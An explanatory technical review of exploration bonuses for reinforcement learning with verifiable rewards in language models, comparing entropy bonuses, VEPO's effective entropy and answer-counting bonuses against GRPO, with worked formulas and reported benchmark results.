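# Novelty and outcome-based exploration bonuses for language-model reasoning

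## Reinforcement learning on checked answers, and why exploration bonuses were added

An exploration bonus is extra reward that a learning system earns for trying something new or rare, on top of its reward for succeeding. Researchers first developed these bonuses for gambling problems and video games. Since about 2025 they have been adapting them to large language models that solve mathematics and programming problems, to counter a side effect of the usual training. Rewarding a model only for correct final answers makes it more accurate, but also tends to make its attempts less varied, so that a hundred attempts at one question keep returning to the same few ideas. A novelty bonus should counteract this, but how well it works depends largely on what counts as new, because a model can keep changing its phrasing without trying a second method.

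The training method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name introduced in *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models. The older practice was to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which outputs people would prefer. RLVR replaces that network with a verifier, a program that decides whether an output is correct. For grade-school arithmetic, the *Tulu 3* verifier extracted the final number in the output, compared it with the known answer, and gave a reward of 10 for a match and 0 otherwise. Later work mostly uses 1 and 0. When the output is code, the verifier is usually a set of unit tests.

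### One training step

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, sampling each from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes this process in reinforcement learning terms for newcomers. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the reward arrives once, when the text is complete. The complete text consists of the trace, which is all the reasoning the model writes down, and the outcome, which is the final answer the trace reaches.

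At each training step, the trainer takes a question, samples a group of solutions from the current model and runs the verifier on each. It then converts the verifier's scores into signed weights called advantages, and updates the model's parameters to make solutions with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

The standard rule for the advantages is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) proposed as a cheaper successor to an algorithm called PPO. PPO needs an extra network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO reads that expectation off the group:

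$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of solution $i$ and $G$ is the size of the group. Every token of a solution gets the same advantage. (*DeepSeekMath* itself still used a learned reward model, with 64 solutions per question.)

If two of the eight solutions in a group are correct, the rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}\approx0.433$. Each correct solution gets $(1-0.25)/0.433\approx+1.73$ and each wrong one gets $(0-0.25)/0.433\approx-0.58$. If only one of the eight were correct, it would get about +2.65, so a correct solution to a hard question gets more weight.

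The update then moves the parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$g=\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\hat A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

where $\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives solution $y_i$ to question $x$. GRPO as first proposed adds two safeguards. Clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability further once it has moved by more than a set fraction from its value at sampling time, and a penalty (the KL term) charges the model for drifting away from a reference copy of itself.

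When rewards are 0 or 1, Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that the sum is $g=\sigma(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)$. Here $\bar s_+$ is the average direction that favours the correct solutions, $\bar s_-$ is the average direction that favours the wrong ones, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If $k$ of $G$ solutions are correct, $\sigma=\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. For a group of eight, $\sigma$ is 0.5 when four are correct, 0.43 when two are correct, and zero when none or all are correct.

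If all eight solutions to a question are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the question contributes nothing to the update. When each solution is correct with probability $p$, this happens to a group of $G$ solutions with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$, which is 66% for $p=0.05$ and $G=8$. On Big-Math, a dataset of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of such groups at 44% for groups of eight. *DAPO* (2025), a variant of GRPO, discards these groups and keeps sampling other questions until the batch is full. That stops them from diluting the batch, but the model still cannot learn from a question it never gets right.

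Clay and colleagues showed that this limit can be abrupt by rewarding models only for producing one exact film quotation. Qwen2-7B, which produced it about 3.5% of the time before training, learned the task after a plateau of 40 steps. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. Partial credit for near misses can get a model past this barrier, but someone has to know what counts as a near miss. For a competition mathematics problem, the researchers' grader checked for five components of a known solution.

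### Many attempts at one question

Training on checked answers also affects how a model performs on questions it can already solve, but seeing this effect takes more than one attempt per question. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled solutions is correct. It matters to anyone who has a verifier, because they can sample many solutions and keep one that passes. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, found that the early programming model Codex solved 28.8% of a set of 164 problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100. More varied samples helped when there were many of them. For one of their models, the best sampling temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more likely as it is raised, was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100.

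To estimate pass@k, the same paper draws $n\ge k$ solutions to a question, counts the $c$ correct ones, and computes

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over questions. The fraction is the share of all possible $k$-sized subsets that contain only wrong solutions. With 4 correct out of 32 and $k=8$, it is $\binom{28}{8}/\binom{32}{8}=3{,}108{,}105/10{,}518{,}300\approx0.30$, so pass@8 is about 0.70. The tempting shortcut is to put the observed rate of 4/32 into $1-(1-p)^k$. That gives 0.66 here, and on average it comes out too low.

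After RLVR, pass@1 usually rises while pass@k at large $k$ often falls, which researchers call diversity collapse. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over a set of competition problems. The last 15 passes barely changed average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks, from 37.3% to 37.7%, but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%, making the model worse for someone who samples 256 solutions.

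GRPO narrows the range of solutions because its formula gives every correct solution in a group the same advantage, however it was reached. Suppose a model solves a question by factoring in 20% of its samples and by drawing a graph in 2%. A group of eight will contain on average 1.6 correct solutions by factoring and 0.16 by graph, so the update reinforces factoring ten times as often, and the gap is wider in the next round. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) found in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* that the narrowing also spreads to questions the model has not solved.

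It is still disputed whether training does more than this sharpening, which only makes answers the model could already produce more likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a gain of 2.1 points in pass@1 for Qwen3-14B and a fall in pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633, and concludes that RLVR finds essentially no problems the starting model could not solve. The fall alone does not establish that. In the Qwen2.5-Math-7B runs, some problems that the starting model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, while a larger number stopped being solvable. When the researchers updated only on problems with no correct solution in the group of eight, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above that of the starting model. They explain that one success in eight suggests $p\approx1/8$, at which pass@256 is already practically 1, so further training on such a problem can make correct answers more likely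 but cannot add to the problems the model can solve. Their main point holds, but the explanation is slightly too simple, because a problem with a true success rate of 1% will show a success in about 8% of groups, and its pass@256 is 92%.

### Exploration bonuses before language models

Under RLVR, then, a model learns nothing from questions it almost never solves, and on other questions it gradually loses its rarer ways of reaching a correct answer. In *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) give the first problem as a reason for deliberate exploration, and they hope exploration will also take models beyond sharpening. The methods they and others used long predate language models.

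The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. A player who always pulls the best-looking arm may settle too early on a mediocre one. The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule picks the arm with the largest value of $\hat R_t(a)+\sqrt{2\log t/n_t(a)}$, where $\hat R_t(a)$ is the arm's average payout so far, $n_t(a)$ is the number of times the player has pulled it and $t$ is the total number of pulls. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) credits the rule to work by Auer in 2002. If arm A has averaged 0.6 over 90 pulls and arm B has averaged 0.4 over 10, their scores after these 100 pulls are 0.92 and 1.36, so the player tries B again. Under this rule, the total loss from pulling inferior arms grows only with the logarithm of the number of pulls.

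In a game or a maze, actions also change the situation, and the bonus is added to the reward instead. The learner receives $r_t=e_t+i_t$, where $e_t$ is the ordinary reward and $i_t$ is the bonus. A classic choice of bonus, from Strehl and Littman in 2008, is $\beta/\sqrt{N(x,a)}$, where $N(x,a)$ counts how often the learner has taken action $a$ in state $x$ and $\beta$ sets the strength. The bonus is $\beta$ the first time, $\beta/2$ the fourth time and $\beta/10$ the hundredth time. The formula uses a square root because the error of an average over $N$ observations shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$.

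Counts stop working when the learner hardly ever sees the same state twice, as with the screens of a video game. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) replaced them with pseudo-counts. They trained a model to assign a probability to each screen, and compared a screen's probability just before the model learned from it, $\rho$, with its probability just after, $\rho'$. The pseudo-count is $\hat N=\rho(1-\rho')/(\rho'-\rho)$. If one more sighting raises a screen's probability from 0.02 to 0.03, then $\hat N=0.02\times0.97/0.01=1.94$, as though the learner had seen it about twice. The probability of a familiar screen would hardly change, so its pseudo-count would be high. With a bonus based on the pseudo-count, their agent consistently got through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which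 most earlier agents scored close to zero.

Random network distillation does not use counts. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) froze a neural network with random weights and trained a second network to predict its output on every screen the agent saw. The bonus is the prediction error, which is small on screens like those already seen and large on unfamiliar ones. Earlier bonuses of this kind rewarded errors in predicting what would happen next, so an agent could get stuck in front of a television showing static, which stays unpredictable. The frozen network avoids this problem because it always gives the same output for the same screen. Their best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms.

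### What counts as a different solution

The direct equivalent for language models would be to count texts, but there are too many possible texts for this to work. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{5000}$ possible texts of 1,000 tokens. Most are gibberish, but even a model with only 100 real choices per trace, each between two equally likely words, could produce about $10^{30}$ traces. Almost every trace it samples is therefore new and gets the same full bonus. Under GRPO, a bonus that every trace gets has no effect. If all eight solutions in the earlier example get an extra 1, the rewards become 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, the mean also rises by 1, and the advantages are still +1.73 and −0.58.

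A useful bonus has to treat some different texts as the same, and it can do so at several levels. Suppose the question asks for the sum of the odd numbers from 1 to 19. One solution pairs 1 with 19, 3 with 17 and so on, which gives five pairs that each add up to 20, for a total of 100. A second matches the first term with the last and works inwards, also getting five twenties, so it uses the same strategy in different words. A third uses the rule that the first $n$ odd numbers add up to $n^2$ and computes $10^2=100$, which is a different strategy with the same final answer. A fourth uses the same rule as the third but miscounts the terms as nine and answers 81.

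Differences in wording are the easiest to measure and differences in strategy the hardest. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) count two correct solutions as different approaches if they differ in mathematical tools, problem setup, or viewpoint, such as coordinates against classical geometry. People can apply this definition fairly well, with two annotators per pair agreeing on 80% of 80 pairs. Two common automatic measures, one based on overlapping word pairs and the other on numerical summaries of meaning, did much worse. Small rewrites, such as turning $y=mx+b$ into $mx-y+b=0$, were enough to make solutions with the same approach score as more different than solutions with different approaches, so a bonus based on either measure would reward paraphrasing.

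*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) defines strategy by how training on one trace affects others, without reference to human judgement. Two traces share a strategy if training on one makes the other more likely and if both respond similarly to training on the remaining traces. On a set of mathematics problems, training on one trace raised the probability of traces that used the same recognisable method far more than that of traces that used different methods, which suggests that this definition roughly matches the everyday one.

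Distinct final answers are easy to count for numerical questions. Song and colleagues found fewer than 50 per question on average, even with a large number of samples. Counting answers still requires a rule for deciding which ones are the same. In the Game of 24, where the player must combine four numbers to make 24, *Answer Probing-Guided Search for Diverse Solution Exploration of LLMs* (2026) treats $7\times5-10-1$ and $7\times5-(10+1)$ as one solution. Comparing the strings would separate them, while comparing their values would merge every correct solution to every puzzle. Whatever the rule, when a question has a single correct answer, all correct solutions share it, so a bonus for new answers can add variety only among the wrong ones.

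Each bonus for language models applies to one of these levels. Rewarding uncertainty over the next token works closest to the level of wording. Counting outcomes ignores both wording and strategy. Rewarding distinct strategies requires a judge to tell them apart. Scores computed from a model's internal activations are harder to place, because the formula doesn't determine which differences between two solutions count as large.

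## Entropy bonuses: rewarding uncertainty over the next token

Reinforcement learning had a remedy for narrowing long before language models needed one: add a reward for staying uncertain. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. If $s_t$ is the question plus the text written so far, the entropy of the next token is

$$H_t=-\sum_v \pi_\theta(v\mid s_t)\log\pi_\theta(v\mid s_t)$$

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit; with natural logarithms it is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Two words with equal probability have an entropy of 1 bit. At 90% and 10% the entropy falls to 0.47 bits, and at 100% and 0% it is zero. Token entropy is the average of $H_t$ over a trace, and the entropy bonus adds it to the training objective with a weight $\beta$:

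$$J(\theta)=J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta)+\beta\,\mathbb E_t[H_t]$$

To see what this does, take the scores (logits) $z_v$ that the model converts into probabilities. Differentiating the entropy gives

$$\frac{\partial H_t}{\partial z_v}=-\pi_v(\log\pi_v+H_t)$$

which is negative for tokens that are likelier than a typical draw and positive for the rest. At a 90/10 split, the bonus lowers the likely token's score and raises the unlikely one's at the same rate, until the two are level. The formula contains no reward, so the push is the same whether the unlikely token leads to a second proof, a synonym or an arithmetic slip. It also continues when all eight solutions in a group are right or all are wrong, cases in which GRPO's own update is zero.

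The bonus counteracts the steady decline in entropy during training. To first order, the entropy at a position changes by minus the covariance between the tokens' log-probabilities and the changes in their scores, so it falls when an update mostly raises the scores of tokens that were already likely. Yu, Li and Wu (2026) tested this formula between neighbouring checkpoints of their training runs in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*. Excluding a run that broke down, the formula correctly predicted whether entropy rose or fell 95.5% of the time.

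### The cost of flattening every position

At most positions in a text, only a few of the vocabulary's tokens make sense. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that, as a result, a small $\beta$ gains little, while a large one causes an "entropy explosion", in which the distribution flattens at most positions. Its proposed fix, SIREN, applies the bonus only to selected tokens and traces, and it anchors the overall level of entropy.

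A flatter distribution makes the end-of-text token more likely. If its probability at each position rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the chance of generating 1,000 tokens without stopping drops from 99% to 37%. *Revisiting LLM Reasoning via Information Bottleneck* (2025) reports shorter responses under a plain entropy bonus and attributes them to this effect. In its experiments, the bonus also lowered the benchmark score from 31.5 to 29.5 with PPO and from 40.6 to 38.1 with DAPO.

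### Putting entropy into the advantage

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Exploration*, use entropy differently. They leave the objective alone and add a term to the advantage of each token:

$$A_t^{\text{shaped}}=A_t+\min\!\left(\alpha H_t,\ \frac{|A_t|}{\kappa}\right)$$

For GRPO, $\alpha=0.4$ and $\kappa=2$. The optimiser treats $H_t$ as a constant, so nothing pushes the model to become more uncertain. The entropy only determines how strongly each token counts. The cap limits the extra term to half the size of the original advantage, so a penalty can never turn into a reward.

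In the earlier group with two correct solutions out of eight, the advantages were +1.73 and −0.58. At a token with an entropy of 2 nats, $\alpha H_t$ is 0.8. This raises a correct solution's advantage to +2.53, but a wrong solution's bonus is capped at 0.29, so its advantage rises only to −0.29. At a near-certain token with an entropy of 0.05 nats, the advantages change only slightly, to +1.75 and −0.56. The model therefore learns faster from successes at uncertain tokens and gets half the usual penalty for failures there. When all the solutions in a group are correct or all are wrong, $A_t$ and the cap are both zero, so the method adds nothing.

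Correlations in traces from Qwen2.5-7B motivated the method. Connecting words such as "first", "because" and "however" had higher entropy than other tokens, and so did sentences in which the model checked its work. These are plausible places for a change of approach, but "first" can equally introduce a reworded version of the same approach. The method also reduces the uncertainty it rewards, because raising the probability of the sampled token at an uncertain point lowers the entropy there and shrinks the bonus at the next visit. Cheng and colleagues present this as a safeguard against over-encouragement, and it is, but it also means the method speeds up learning at uncertain points more than it preserves alternatives there.

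They report better pass@k with as many as 256 samples. Two groups later reran the method as a baseline and found little or no improvement in pass@k. Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, measured pass@32 of 77.6% against GRPO's 77.2% on a 7B model, and 68.1% against 70.1% on a 1.5B model. Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, found almost no change in pass@k at 1.5B (61.5% against 61.6%), though average accuracy rose from 34.9% to 38.2%. Both groups started from models already distilled from a stronger reasoner, whereas Cheng and colleagues started from base models, which may explain some of the difference.

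### How much of the entropy lies in the answer

The chain rule of entropy connects token entropy, which describes single steps, to sequence entropy, which describes whole traces. Under this rule, the uncertainty about two things equals the uncertainty about the first plus the uncertainty that remains about the second once the first is known. Applying the rule token by token shows that sequence entropy equals the expected sum of $H_t$. Token entropy is an average over tokens, so it doesn't reflect the length of a trace. Traces of 1,000 tokens at 0.1 bits each have 100 bits of entropy in total, twice as much as traces of 100 tokens at 0.5 bits each.

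The same rule separates variety in answers from variety in everything else. Let $Y$ be the trace and $O$ the outcome. Their joint entropy expands in two ways:

$$H(Y,O)=H(Y)+H(O\mid Y)=H(O)+H(Y\mid O)$$

Anyone who has the trace can read the answer off it, so $H(O\mid Y)=0$ and

$$H(Y)=H(O)+H(Y\mid O)$$

The entropy of traces is the entropy of answers plus the entropy of traces given the answer. Yu, Li and Wu decompose it the same way, but with the verifier's verdict in place of the answer, and then split the correct traces further by strategy.

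Three toy models show how little we can learn from total entropy. Each writes 100-token traces in which every token is certain except at the choices listed, where the options are equally likely.

| Free choices in the trace | Entropy of traces | Entropy of answers | Entropy given the answer | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty choices of synonym, one answer | 20 bits | 0 | 20 bits | 0.20 bits |
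| One choice between two methods with different answers | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 | 0.01 bits |
| One choice between two methods with the same answer | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit | 0.01 bits |

The model with free synonyms can write about a million different traces and earns twenty times the bonus of either of the others. If its one answer is wrong, pass@k is zero for every $k$. A model that chooses between two methods with different answers, one of them right, has a pass@8 of $1-1/2^8$, or 99.6%. It has the same entropy as the model whose two methods agree, so the bonus does not distinguish a second answer from a second method of reaching the same answer. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that in practice a model can remain uncertain from token to token while its final solutions collapse to a few.

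The bonus also tends to increase variety where doing so reduces reward least. Suppose a model chooses between two synonyms, and between a method that gives the right answer (reward 1) and one that gives a wrong answer (reward 0). The distribution that maximises expected reward plus $\beta$ times the entropy of traces gives each trace a probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its reward. The synonyms are equally likely for any $\beta$ because the choice between them doesn't affect reward. The right method is $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as the wrong one, or about 148 times as likely at $\beta=0.2$.

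If both methods give the right answer and each can be worded in equally many ways, they too end up at 50/50. So in principle, an entropy bonus preserves a second correct strategy. But the entropy is averaged over the whole trace, and the choice of method may occupy only one position out of several hundred, so it contributes only a small share of the average.

### Experiments with the plain bonus

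*DyJR* (2026) directly compares entropy bonuses with its own replay method on Qwen3-4B-Base. The replay method stores recent correct traces and penalises the model for letting their probability fall, so it preserves particular solutions that have already worked. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, GRPO scored 29.8%, GRPO with a standard entropy bonus 29.7%, GRPO with an entropy bonus that changed during training 30.3%, and the replay method 34.1%. Both entropy results come from single runs, and the paper does not report $\beta$, so they rule out an easy gain but not a gain from careful tuning.

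In the same work, GRPO reduced the variety of ways a model approached a problem. The researchers first taught the model five ways of turning a question into an SQL database query. One split the problem into parts, for example, and another began with a query plan. Each opened with its own phrase so that a program could count them. Before reinforcement learning, the model used all five ways within 32 samples on about 80% of questions. After GRPO, it used only one on 95% of questions. After training with the replay method, it still used two or more on 89%.

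An even choice among five methods contributes only about 2.3 bits of entropy to a trace, while the wording may contribute a hundred. A model could therefore use one method every time and keep the same total entropy by varying its phrasing slightly more. This is a prediction, because nobody has run this test with the entropy bonus. The opening phrase also only names a method, and the model may not have followed it.

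*DyJR* partly checked this on mathematics by having a language model, GPT-5.6-sol, sort 16 complete derivations for each of 50 problems by strategy. The starting model used at least two strategies on 78% of the problems, the GRPO model on 12% and the replay model on 58%. These counts include coherent strategies that led to wrong answers.

Yu, Li and Wu compared six training objectives on 3B and 7B models, with one run each, and found that the objectives that kept more entropy did not tend to do better. This suggests that entropy does not track useful exploration. One objective, GTPO, drove token entropy close to zero early in training and still finished at 61.0% and 71.0% on the MATH500 benchmark. Among the 3B models, the objective with the best average accuracy finished with some of the lowest entropy.

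Uncertainty is also unevenly distributed within a trace. Yu, Jang and Yu (2026), in *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR*, studied a sampling method that returns to chosen points in a finished trace and generates new continuations from them. When they branched at the highest-entropy tokens, 23.6% of pairs of branching points lay within 5% of the trace's length of each other, compared with 8.9% when they branched at random points. Much of the search therefore went into rewriting the same passage.

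The continuations from those points looked the most varied, judged by the distance between numerical summaries of their meaning, but they included a correct solution for only 12.0% of problems. Branching at equally spaced points raised this to 13.3%. Averaging entropy over whole sentences and branching at the start of the most uncertain ones raised it to 17.3%, with almost the same measured variety. The comparison tested entropy only as a guide to where to branch, and none of the models was trained on an entropy bonus. But the result fits the toy models, because a cluster of uncertain tokens can be several decisions about how to phrase one step. It also suggests that uncertainty is a better signal when measured over a unit larger than a word.

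Cao and colleagues report the best result for the plain bonus. On a 1.5B model, it raised pass@k, averaged over six benchmarks and $k$ of 8, 16 and 32, from 61.6% to 65.3%, and average accuracy from 34.9% to 40.8%. The baseline was weak because GRPO alone had lowered average accuracy from the untrained model's 37.8%, so some of the gain may come from avoiding that damage. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where GRPO behaved better, averaging their six benchmark scores gives a smaller improvement, from 60.7% to 62.8% in pass@16 and from 38.7% to 39.6% in accuracy. They also saw entropy explode during training with the bonus, and their method, which restrains the model only at low-entropy tokens, did better than the bonus in both settings.

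### Counting only correct traces

Fu and colleagues argue that the basic mistake is to reward variety among wrong solutions. They define effective entropy as the part of sequence entropy that comes from correct traces:

$$H_{\text{eff}}=-\sum_y r(y)\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

where $r(y)$ is 1 if the verifier accepts trace $y$ and 0 otherwise. Their method, VEPO, adds $\beta H_{\text{eff}}$ to the GRPO objective. The gradient is

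$$\nabla_\theta H_{\text{eff}}=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,r(y)\,(-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-1)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big]$$

VEPO gives wrong traces a weight of zero and correct traces a positive weight that grows as their probability shrinks. The weight would turn negative for a trace with a probability above $1/e$, about 37%, but no long trace comes near that. Every correct solution therefore gets extra reinforcement, and improbable ones get slightly more. Unlike GRPO, VEPO still reinforces correct solutions when the whole group is correct.

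Their case against ordinary entropy rests on numbers. If there are $S$ correct traces and $N$ wrong ones, the distribution that maximises reward plus $\beta$ times sequence entropy gives wrong traces a total probability of

$$\frac{N}{N+S\,e^{1/\beta}}$$

Since $N$ is vastly larger than $S$, they conclude that the bonus must put substantial probability on errors, but this depends on $\beta$ more than they acknowledge. The verifier reads only the final answer, so any text that ends in the right answer counts as correct, even if the rest is nonsense. If the answer takes five tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, wrong texts outnumber accepted ones by roughly $10^{25}$ to 1. The factor $e^{1/\beta}$ exceeds that ratio when $\beta$ is below about 0.017. The plain entropy bonus in their experiments used 0.001, so almost no probability would fall on wrong answers at the theoretical optimum. The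 bonus does harm during training, before the model reaches that optimum, because it raises the probability of unlikely tokens at every step before the model has learned which of them are safe.

The same reasoning applies to effective entropy. In theory, its optimum is a uniform distribution over every trace the verifier accepts, most of which would be nonsense followed by the right answer. Training does not come close to this optimum because the model learns only from traces it samples. In a blind audit, 93.0% of VEPO's correct traces were logically sound, compared with 92.5% of GRPO's.

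A uniform distribution over correct traces is also not uniform over strategies. If one strategy allows twenty choices between two synonyms and another allows ten, the first has $2^{20}$ traces and the second $2^{10}$, so the first gets 99.9% of the probability. Entropy over correct traces therefore still mixes variety in wording with variety in strategy.

VEPO still outperformed the plain bonus. The 7B model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, with 32 samples per question.

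| Training method, 7B | Average accuracy (%) | pass@32 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 58.9 | 77.2 |
| GRPO with plain entropy bonus | 59.2 | 76.9 |
| GRPO with a constant extra weight on correct traces | 59.9 | 77.7 |
| VEPO | 61.1 | 78.5 |
| VEPO, normalised by length | 61.2 | 78.6 |

The accuracy gain over GRPO ranged from 1.9 to 2.4 points across three training seeds. A constant weight on correct traces, which uses no entropy, accounts for 1.0 point of the 2.2-point gain. Making the weight depend on the trace's probability adds the other 1.2 points.

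Because the log-probability of a trace is a sum over its tokens, that dependence gives long traces large weights merely for being long. For example, two correct traces that both average −0.1 nats per token, one with 500 tokens and the other with 2,000, have weights of 49 and 199. If the shorter one opened with a move that the model makes only 1% of the time, that would add $\ln 100\approx4.6$ nats and raise its weight to about 54, still only about a quarter of the weight of the long, routine solution.

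Dividing each trace's contribution by its length removes this advantage, and accuracy and pass@32 hardly change in the table, so the benchmark gain does not come from length. But normalising does not make the weight sensitive to strategy. Averaged over 500 tokens, the rare opening move contributes 0.009 nats per token, and slightly unusual phrasing could easily contribute as much.

In the earlier example, the model solves a question by factoring in 20% of its samples and by drawing a graph in 2%. If each method leaves about 100 nats of freedom in the wording, VEPO's weights are roughly 100.6 for a factoring solution and 102.9 for a graph. Each graph solution gets 2% more weight, but the model samples ten times as many factoring solutions, so the total push still favours factoring by 9.8 to 1. The weight that all traces share cancels out, as a uniform bonus does under GRPO, only when nearly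 every sample is correct. The remaining 2.3-nat difference then favours the graph.

Fu and colleagues measured strategies directly. They compared equal numbers of correct solutions from each model, because a model with more correct solutions will tend to show more strategies for that reason alone. They took the 441 MATH500 problems on which the GRPO and VEPO models both had at least eight correct traces out of 32, drew eight from each model, and averaged over 10,000 draws. They removed the final answers and grouped the traces by the similarity of their embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning. GRPO's eight traces fell into 2.31 clusters on average and VEPO's into 2.68, a difference of 0.37 with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 0.50. The largest cluster held 68% of GRPO's traces and 61% of VEPO's.

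Measures of this kind can mistake paraphrase for a change of approach, and because VEPO rewards unusual wording, this error would favour it. The researchers guarded against this more carefully than most. Before comparing the models, they set the threshold for "same strategy" on pairs labelled by two mathematicians, and on separate pairs the clustering reached a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.84. The difference was 0.31 with another embedding model and 0.34 when traces were matched by length. The increase is probably real, though modest. The test cannot establish that ignoring wrong traces caused it, because it compared VEPO only with GRPO. The researchers left out the model trained with a plain entropy bonus, the comparison that would answer this question, as well as the constant-weight and length-normalised versions.

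### What speaks for entropy

Entropy bonuses are practical because they need only the probabilities that the model already computes. They don't need an answer parser, which is useful for long proofs and programs that may have no short answer to count. They also don't need a judge of strategies, which would add computation and mistakes. Plain entropy doesn't need a verifier either, though VEPO does.

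Entropy bonuses depend heavily on tuning, and some tuned forms help. Cao and colleagues found gains, and so did Fu and colleagues when they tested AEPO, which steers entropy towards a target instead of always raising it. In their 7B comparison, AEPO reached a pass@32 of 78.1%, which was 0.9 points above GRPO and too close to VEPO's 78.5% for their test to separate the two. A target also directly addresses the explosion problem, because the push towards higher entropy can weaken once the model is uncertain enough. But it does not determine whether the model is uncertain about the phrasing, the method or the answer.

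## Counting final answers across the whole training run

A bonus that counts final answers, unlike an entropy bonus, does not respond to changes in wording. In September 2025, Song and colleagues proposed a bonus that depends on how often the model has given the same answer to the same question at any earlier point in training. They call this historical exploration. It is meant to cover many answers over the whole run, even if all the solutions in a single group agree. Their paper also proposes a penalty for repeats within a group and proves theorems about a simplified bandit. Song lists the work as a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper. In the slides for a talk on 29 October, *Harnessing Additional Feedback in LLM Post-Training*, Song renames the variants but keeps essentially the same formulas.

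### Training as a way of drawing samples

Song and colleagues first treated a training run as one long series of samples. If each pass over the data draws $n$ solutions per question, then $T$ passes draw $nT$, so 20 passes with 16 samples each draw 320. They compared these with $nT$ solutions per question from the fixed starting model. For both, they tracked how many training questions had at least one correct solution so far and how many distinct answers had appeared per question.

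The comparison used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base on the 7,500 training questions of the MATH dataset and 3,840 harder ones from the data released with DAPO. At first, the models solved new questions faster during training than with plain sampling. Their progress then slowed more sharply, and they solved fewer questions in total. They also produced fewer distinct answers per question during training, even on questions they had not yet answered correctly.

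This is expected on solved questions, because training concentrates on the right answer. It is surprising on unsolved questions, because a question contributes no reward gradient until the model first solves it. If questions did not affect one another, the model would keep answering an unsolved question exactly as the starting model does. Song uses this thought experiment to argue that training should do no worse than plain sampling.

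If questions were independent, as in the thought experiment, the wait for a first success would follow the same distribution under training and plain sampling, so the two curves of solved questions would match apart from chance. The early lead and the later deficit must therefore both come from training on some questions affecting others, at first helpfully and then harmfully. The comparison of distinct answers is slightly harder to interpret, because training and plain sampling leave different questions unsolved.

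For example, suppose the starting model reaches the right answer to a question in 1% of its attempts. In 320 attempts, it has a 96% chance of finding that answer at least once. If training on other questions cuts the rate to 0.1% after the first 80 attempts, the chance over all 320 attempts drops to 65%.

### How narrowing spreads to unsolved questions

A model uses one set of parameters for all questions, so an update on one question changes its answers to others. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, write the effect of a small update as

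$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\approx\eta\,\hat A(x,y)\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $y$ is a sampled solution to question $x$, and $y'$ is a possible solution to a different question $x'$. The reward for $y'$ does not appear in the formula. If the two gradients point in similar directions, reinforcing $y$ makes $y'$ more likely too, and if they point in opposing directions, it makes $y'$ less likely.

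For example, training might reward a model for starting its solutions to sequence problems with a standard formula. The model then becomes more likely to start the same way on an unsolved problem that the formula cannot handle. Since the probabilities of all openings must add up to 1, the openings that might have worked become less likely.

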